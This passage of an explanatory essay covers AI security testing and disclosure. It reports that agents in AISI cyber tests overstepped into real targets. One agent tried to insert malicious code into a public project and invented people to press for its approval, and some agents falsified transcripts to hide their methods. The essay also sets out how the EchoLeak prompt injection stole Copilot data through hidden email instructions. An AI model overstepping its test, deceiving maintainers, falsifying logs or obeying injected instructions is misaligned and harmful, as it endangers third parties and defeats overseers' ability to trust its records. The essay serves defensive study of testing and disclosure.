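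Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access so that they would have the same resources as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

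In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. Its staff stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the activity, about three days after it began. They have since searched about 40,000 older records for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

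Faulty tasks contributed here too. Some prompts wrongly led the agents to think the task had no solution within the rules. But faulty tasks can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

Countermeasure research has had accidents like these before. Terman's engineers jammed the Boston police radios for half an hour, although their jammer did not search for new targets when the first one proved difficult.

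### Containment and its cost in realism

The new precautions are similar in all three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to cut off the internet by default and to check the isolation before every test. They should also confirm that each task has a solution and let the model look for gaps in the sandbox under close supervision. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", because a model told "you do not have internet access" has a reason to think that any connection it finds is fake. Monitors should watch each run live and stop it if the model oversteps.

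AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. OpenAI is isolating its sandboxes more strictly and monitoring more of its models' reasoning. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company also halts any process that has a security alert unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may matter most because it makes stopping the default, whereas the June test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

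Live monitors also have weaknesses. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reviews records after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which kept describing the internet as simulated, and about half when the reasoning was removed.

Closing the network also makes a test less realistic, much as limits on jamming near airliners do on a radar range. An agent without the internet may perform worse than a real attacker would, and it has more reason to suspect a test. Recognising the test can then distort the result in the opposite direction from the one in the invented example. In Anthropic's simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the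 model had correctly described some part of the situation as fake.

So the 82 per cent may overstate what Mythos 5 would do to real targets. But in July the same model had called the real internet a simulation and attacked it, so it can still do harm when it treats a setting as fake.

### What a credible test range would control and record

Testers on a range have to specify the whole system under test, including the model's version, instructions and safeguards. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in production. Testers therefore have to run the product as sold to predict what customers will experience.

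The physical setting also matters when a model controls a vehicle or reads a sensor. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested their attacks and defences at sea on autonomous vessels and found notable differences from laboratory results. Their defence, which cross-checks several sensors, reduced the damage from some attacks by up to 100 per cent, but reduced the damage from coordinated attacks on several sensors by at most 35 per cent.

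The test should state how much knowledge, time and money the attackers have, and leave them free to change their methods. If the range reports how long each successful attack took, a developer can see whether a defence merely delays attacks. Testers who use a stand-in model should confirm a sample of successes and failures on the real one, because that is the only way to learn how well the stand-in predicts the real model's behaviour.

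To account for models recognising tests, testers could run the same task in several versions that differ only in how artificial they look. If behaviour changes between versions, the result depends on what the model takes the setting to be, whether or not it says so. The range should also include tasks without a solution, because Anthropic had never tested such tasks together with mixed signs of reality before the incidents. But testers should include them deliberately and run them under the strongest isolation.

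Varying a test's conditions is probably more useful than repeating it. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary runs would have only about a 4 per cent chance of including a harmful one. But every model Anthropic tried in the simulation with an impossible task behaved harmfully.

The records need protection from the agents. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined to hide how they had obtained their answers. The falsified parts were small, but a log that an agent can edit is poor evidence of what the agent did. The range should use separate machines to record network traffic and commands, and should store the model's stated reasoning separately from its actions so that reviewers can judge the actions alone.

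After an incident, investigators also need to know which models were involved and which safeguards were active. METR's list of questions, which The Decoder reports, also covers whether agents deceived people or worked together, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether a particular part of their training was the cause. Answering the last question requires access to the developer's training records, which few outside testers have.

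Before a model's release, testers should write down how often they expect each kind of failure, then compare those predictions with what happens in use. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5, and has since added the incidents to its standard tests.

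## How knowledge of AI attacks is catalogued, shared and withheld

An attack that testers develop on one company's AI model may also work on rival models. Their users can't guard against it until somebody tells them, but a public warning also reaches attackers. Software companies have dealt with this problem for decades by cataloguing flaws and agreeing when to publish them, and several organisations are now trying to do the same for AI.

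### One kind of attack in four catalogues

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that reads its user's emails and documents. The attacker only had to send the victim an email containing hidden instructions, a type of attack called prompt injection. When the victim later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, followed the instructions, and put confidential text into the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the text to the attacker. Microsoft blocked the attack on its own servers by May, and the attack was made public in June under the name EchoLeak. Microsoft knew of no customers who had lost data.

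Four public catalogues cover this kind of attack. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, which describes the methods attackers use against AI systems. NIST publishes the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives a number to each publicly known flaw in a software product, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, mostly from the news.

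| Catalogue | What it records about prompt injection | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | How the method works, possible defences, and some past attacks stage by stage | Which products are vulnerable today |
| NIST taxonomy | Definitions, what attackers can achieve, and research on attacks and defences | Flaws in particular products |
| CVE and the National Vulnerability Database | The affected product and the severity of the flaw | Usually the text of the attack, and weaknesses common to all language models |
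| AI Incident Database | What happened, and who was reportedly responsible or harmed | Attacks that nobody reported, and most technical detail |

EchoLeak has a CVE number because it was a flaw in a particular product. The entry describes the flaw in one sentence, as a way for an outsider to obtain information through Copilot, and Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. But the attack worked because language models tend to follow instructions in whatever they read, and that tendency has no CVE number. An administrator could check every numbered flaw and still not learn that a new AI assistant was vulnerable to the same method.

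### Recognising an attack that nobody has catalogued

A radar warning receiver checks its threat library automatically, but AI catalogues are mostly written for people, who have to read an entry and decide what to change. Storing the exact wording of past attacks would help little, because an attacker can translate or rephrase a prompt injection. The closest AI equivalent of a threat library is a filter trained on known attacks. Most of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past such filters.

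The effects of an attack vary less than its wording. However the attacker phrases the email, EchoLeak works only if the stolen text reaches an outside address. Microsoft had restricted where images could come from, but Aim got round this by routing the request through one of Microsoft's own services. A catalogue entry that recorded this step would let other companies check whether their approved services could leak data in the same way, and might help them stop prompt injections with new wording. ATLAS's case studies come closest to such an entry because they describe an attack as a series of actions.

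Entries can also go out of date quickly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a July 2022 workshop of security experts, lawyers and officials, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a weakness may disappear when a developer retrains a model, or exist only in some customers' adapted versions of it. It can be hard to say what counts as an attack, since someone who wears sunglasses may defeat a face-recognition system without meaning to.

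### How a finding reaches other people

A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the developer first. The developer reproduces the attack, prepares a fix and agrees on a publication date with the researcher. These steps took about five months for EchoLeak.

Some developers use bug bounties to pay for reports of attacks. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks when it opened its general bounty programme in 2023. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Entrants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so other companies would learn what they found only if OpenAI chose to share it.

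Researchers also take some legal risk. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. Participants in Musser and colleagues' workshop saw no need at the time to amend such laws for AI. But the department's policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. Researchers probably worry more often about losing the account, because a researcher who sends thousands of jailbreaks looks much like a criminal doing the same thing.

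Developers sometimes tell one another what they find. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies tested each other's public models that summer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated abuse, while OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models. A competitor has a good reason to search hard for flaws, but customers were already using these models by the time of the tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats, though outsiders can't tell how much they exchange.

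### What Senator Warner's bill would add

Senator Warner's bill in the U.S. Senate contains the most detailed plan for a government catalogue. It would give NIST a year to set up a public database of AI security and safety incidents, which companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics could report voluntarily. NIST would link all reports of the same event and identify its causes, including any in the AI system itself or in how people deployed or used it. It would give priority to incidents that involved critical infrastructure, could do very serious harm or affected widely used systems. The bill would also require companies to hand over models for testing.

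Reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and public entries would conceal the identity of any affected party that had not agreed to be named. This should make companies more willing to report. But the bill doesn't say whether the developer counts as an affected party. If it does, an entry might describe a prompt injection without naming the product, and customers would not know whether they were using it. NIST would also have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, but the developer could not veto publication.

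The bill would require NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors CVE, to start adapting the existing databases to AI within 180 days. They would also have to identify AI weaknesses that don't suit those databases and find another way to handle them. This second requirement is sensible because listing every jailbreak as a software flaw could produce a huge number of entries that nobody could close.

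Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, US agencies decide together whether to tell a software company about a flaw the government has found or keep it secret, usually for intelligence work. The bill would also give these agencies 90 days to report on whether the process can handle AI weaknesses or would send developers too many notices. The review would matter most if the NSA both defended American models and attacked foreign ones.

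The bill would also have the NSA run a pilot programme for at least three years to share intelligence about foreign threats with companies that supply AI to federal agencies. Companies that shared information under this part of the bill would be protected from lawsuits. Independent researchers who reported jailbreaks would not get that protection, although they have the least money to defend themselves.

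### Why software disclosure rules fit AI badly

Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw can usually wait to publish until there is a fix, which then protects the customers who install it. Musser and colleagues warned that fixing an AI model may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at its normal work, or be impossible. They expected developers to leave models with known weaknesses online and reduce the risk in other ways. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak blocked that attack on Copilot, but it didn't give Copilot a reliable way to distinguish an email's contents from an instruction. Researchers who had to wait for a complete fix might never be able to publish.

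One attack may also work on several companies' models, since jailbreaks often transfer between similar models. The person who finds such an attack has to warn several competitors, who will respond at different speeds. If one company publishes the attack as soon as it has protected its own customers, it exposes the customers of companies that haven't yet done so.

Open-weight models are harder still, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. This matters less for jailbreaks, because someone who has the weights can often retrain the model to remove its safeguards instead. But it matters a great deal for prompt injection, where the victims are the people and businesses that run the model as an agent. They would want to protect themselves, but the developer may not know who they are, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them.

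### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had used them to find weaknesses in the cryptography that protects internet traffic. The companies had to decide what to publish about an attack that others might copy and that defenders would need years to guard against. AI developers may face the same decision over attacks on their own models.

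A weakness in cryptography can be harmless or disastrous. The best publicly known general attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve, a common basis for encryption and digital signatures, needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that did a billion billion steps per second would take about 11 trillion years to finish it. A newly discovered method that needed only 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be 268 million times faster, but the same machine would still need about 40,000 years. If the method needed 2⁸⁰ steps, the machine would finish in two weeks.

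Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the US government had said which algorithms were affected, or whether the discoveries weakened or completely broke them. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government, but outsiders cannot check this without the dates.

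VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the civilian testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked them to pause the work. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputes reports that it made such a request.

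A few others learned of the discovery before the public did, or at least learned more about it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of it from its American partner through classified channels. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post in which Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something".

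In a public warning on 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say these methods rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and eight technology companies endorsed the NSA's guidance. Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account three days later, after consulting the government on what to disclose and when.

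Telling people to hurry and telling them not to worry can both be good advice. Replacing cryptography takes years, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. New encryption won't protect data they collected before the change.

Defenders could do a lot without knowing the attack. *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes guidance that told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods and to record which algorithms each system used. It also suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advised ordinary users simply to keep their software up to date. Britain's agency said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of the country's internet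 traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

But defensive advice can reveal part of what it is meant to protect. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the advisory with the NSA's earlier recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. That conclusion is plausible but unconfirmed. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm it hasn't approved isn't necessarily insecure.

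### Publishing an attack or keeping it secret

The strongest argument for publication is that outsiders find what developers miss, as Nasr and colleagues' attacks showed. Anthropic tested a filter meant to stop jailbreaks of Claude in a private bounty programme, where 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. It then opened a challenge to the public in February 2025, and four people got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had changed the filter to refuse fewer harmless requests, but the public challenge still found weaknesses in the changed version.

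One option is for a few trusted experts to check a finding in private before it is published. Anthropic did this in November 2026 with a discovery about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods. It showed its results to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published them on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group released its own assessment and found no practical break of the standards in use (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*). Even this fairly careful process set off rumours, partly because the group's new website appeared before its findings.

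Outsiders couldn't check the December discovery in the same way. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can test a complete attack by running its code, while subtler results need formal proofs and experts to interpret them. Britain's agency called the discovery new and valid but gave no evidence. Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), was that the people who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. Private review is much less reassuring if the reviewers can't disagree publicly.

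Publication can also put pressure on companies to repair flaws. The December case suggests that much of this pressure comes from announcing that a problem exists, since companies promised to move faster even though nobody had published the method. But the lack of detail led to alarming speculation, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to understand the warnings. Pressure achieves less when nobody knows how to repair the flaw, as with prompt injection in general.

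The main argument for secrecy is that many attacks are easy to copy. A jailbreak is only text, so someone who couldn't have invented it can paste it into a chatbot. The counterargument is that secrecy doesn't stop capable attackers from discovering the same attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses within what they call "recent months". They don't say whether they found the same ones, which weakens this as evidence of repeated discovery.

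Slow repair is another reason to withhold a method, but it also gives rivals more time to find the method themselves. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance each month of independently discovering a secret flaw. The chance that an attacker finds it before the repair is finished is about 26 per cent if the repair takes six months (1 − 0.95⁶) and about 84 per cent if it takes three years (1 − 0.95³⁶). Someone could also steal the method from the company that found it, which VandeHei says some US intelligence officials feared China might do. Long secrecy is therefore useful only if defenders start repairing at once. Britain wasted such time by preparing slowly before it used Window in 1943.

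Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that researchers should be careful about when they disclose an attack but should not slow the research itself. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so this view is not disinterested. The distinction is still a good one, because stopping the research would leave defenders knowing less while everyone else continued.

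Announcing the problem and the remedy before the method was right for cryptography. The companies and the government should now set a date for naming the affected algorithms, and let outside experts publish their judgement of how serious the weaknesses are. Jailbreaks and prompt injections need a different arrangement because they may never be completely fixed. Once developers have had a few weeks to respond, they could publish the general method, the models it affects and how often it succeeds, but withhold working prompts that would help people do serious harm.
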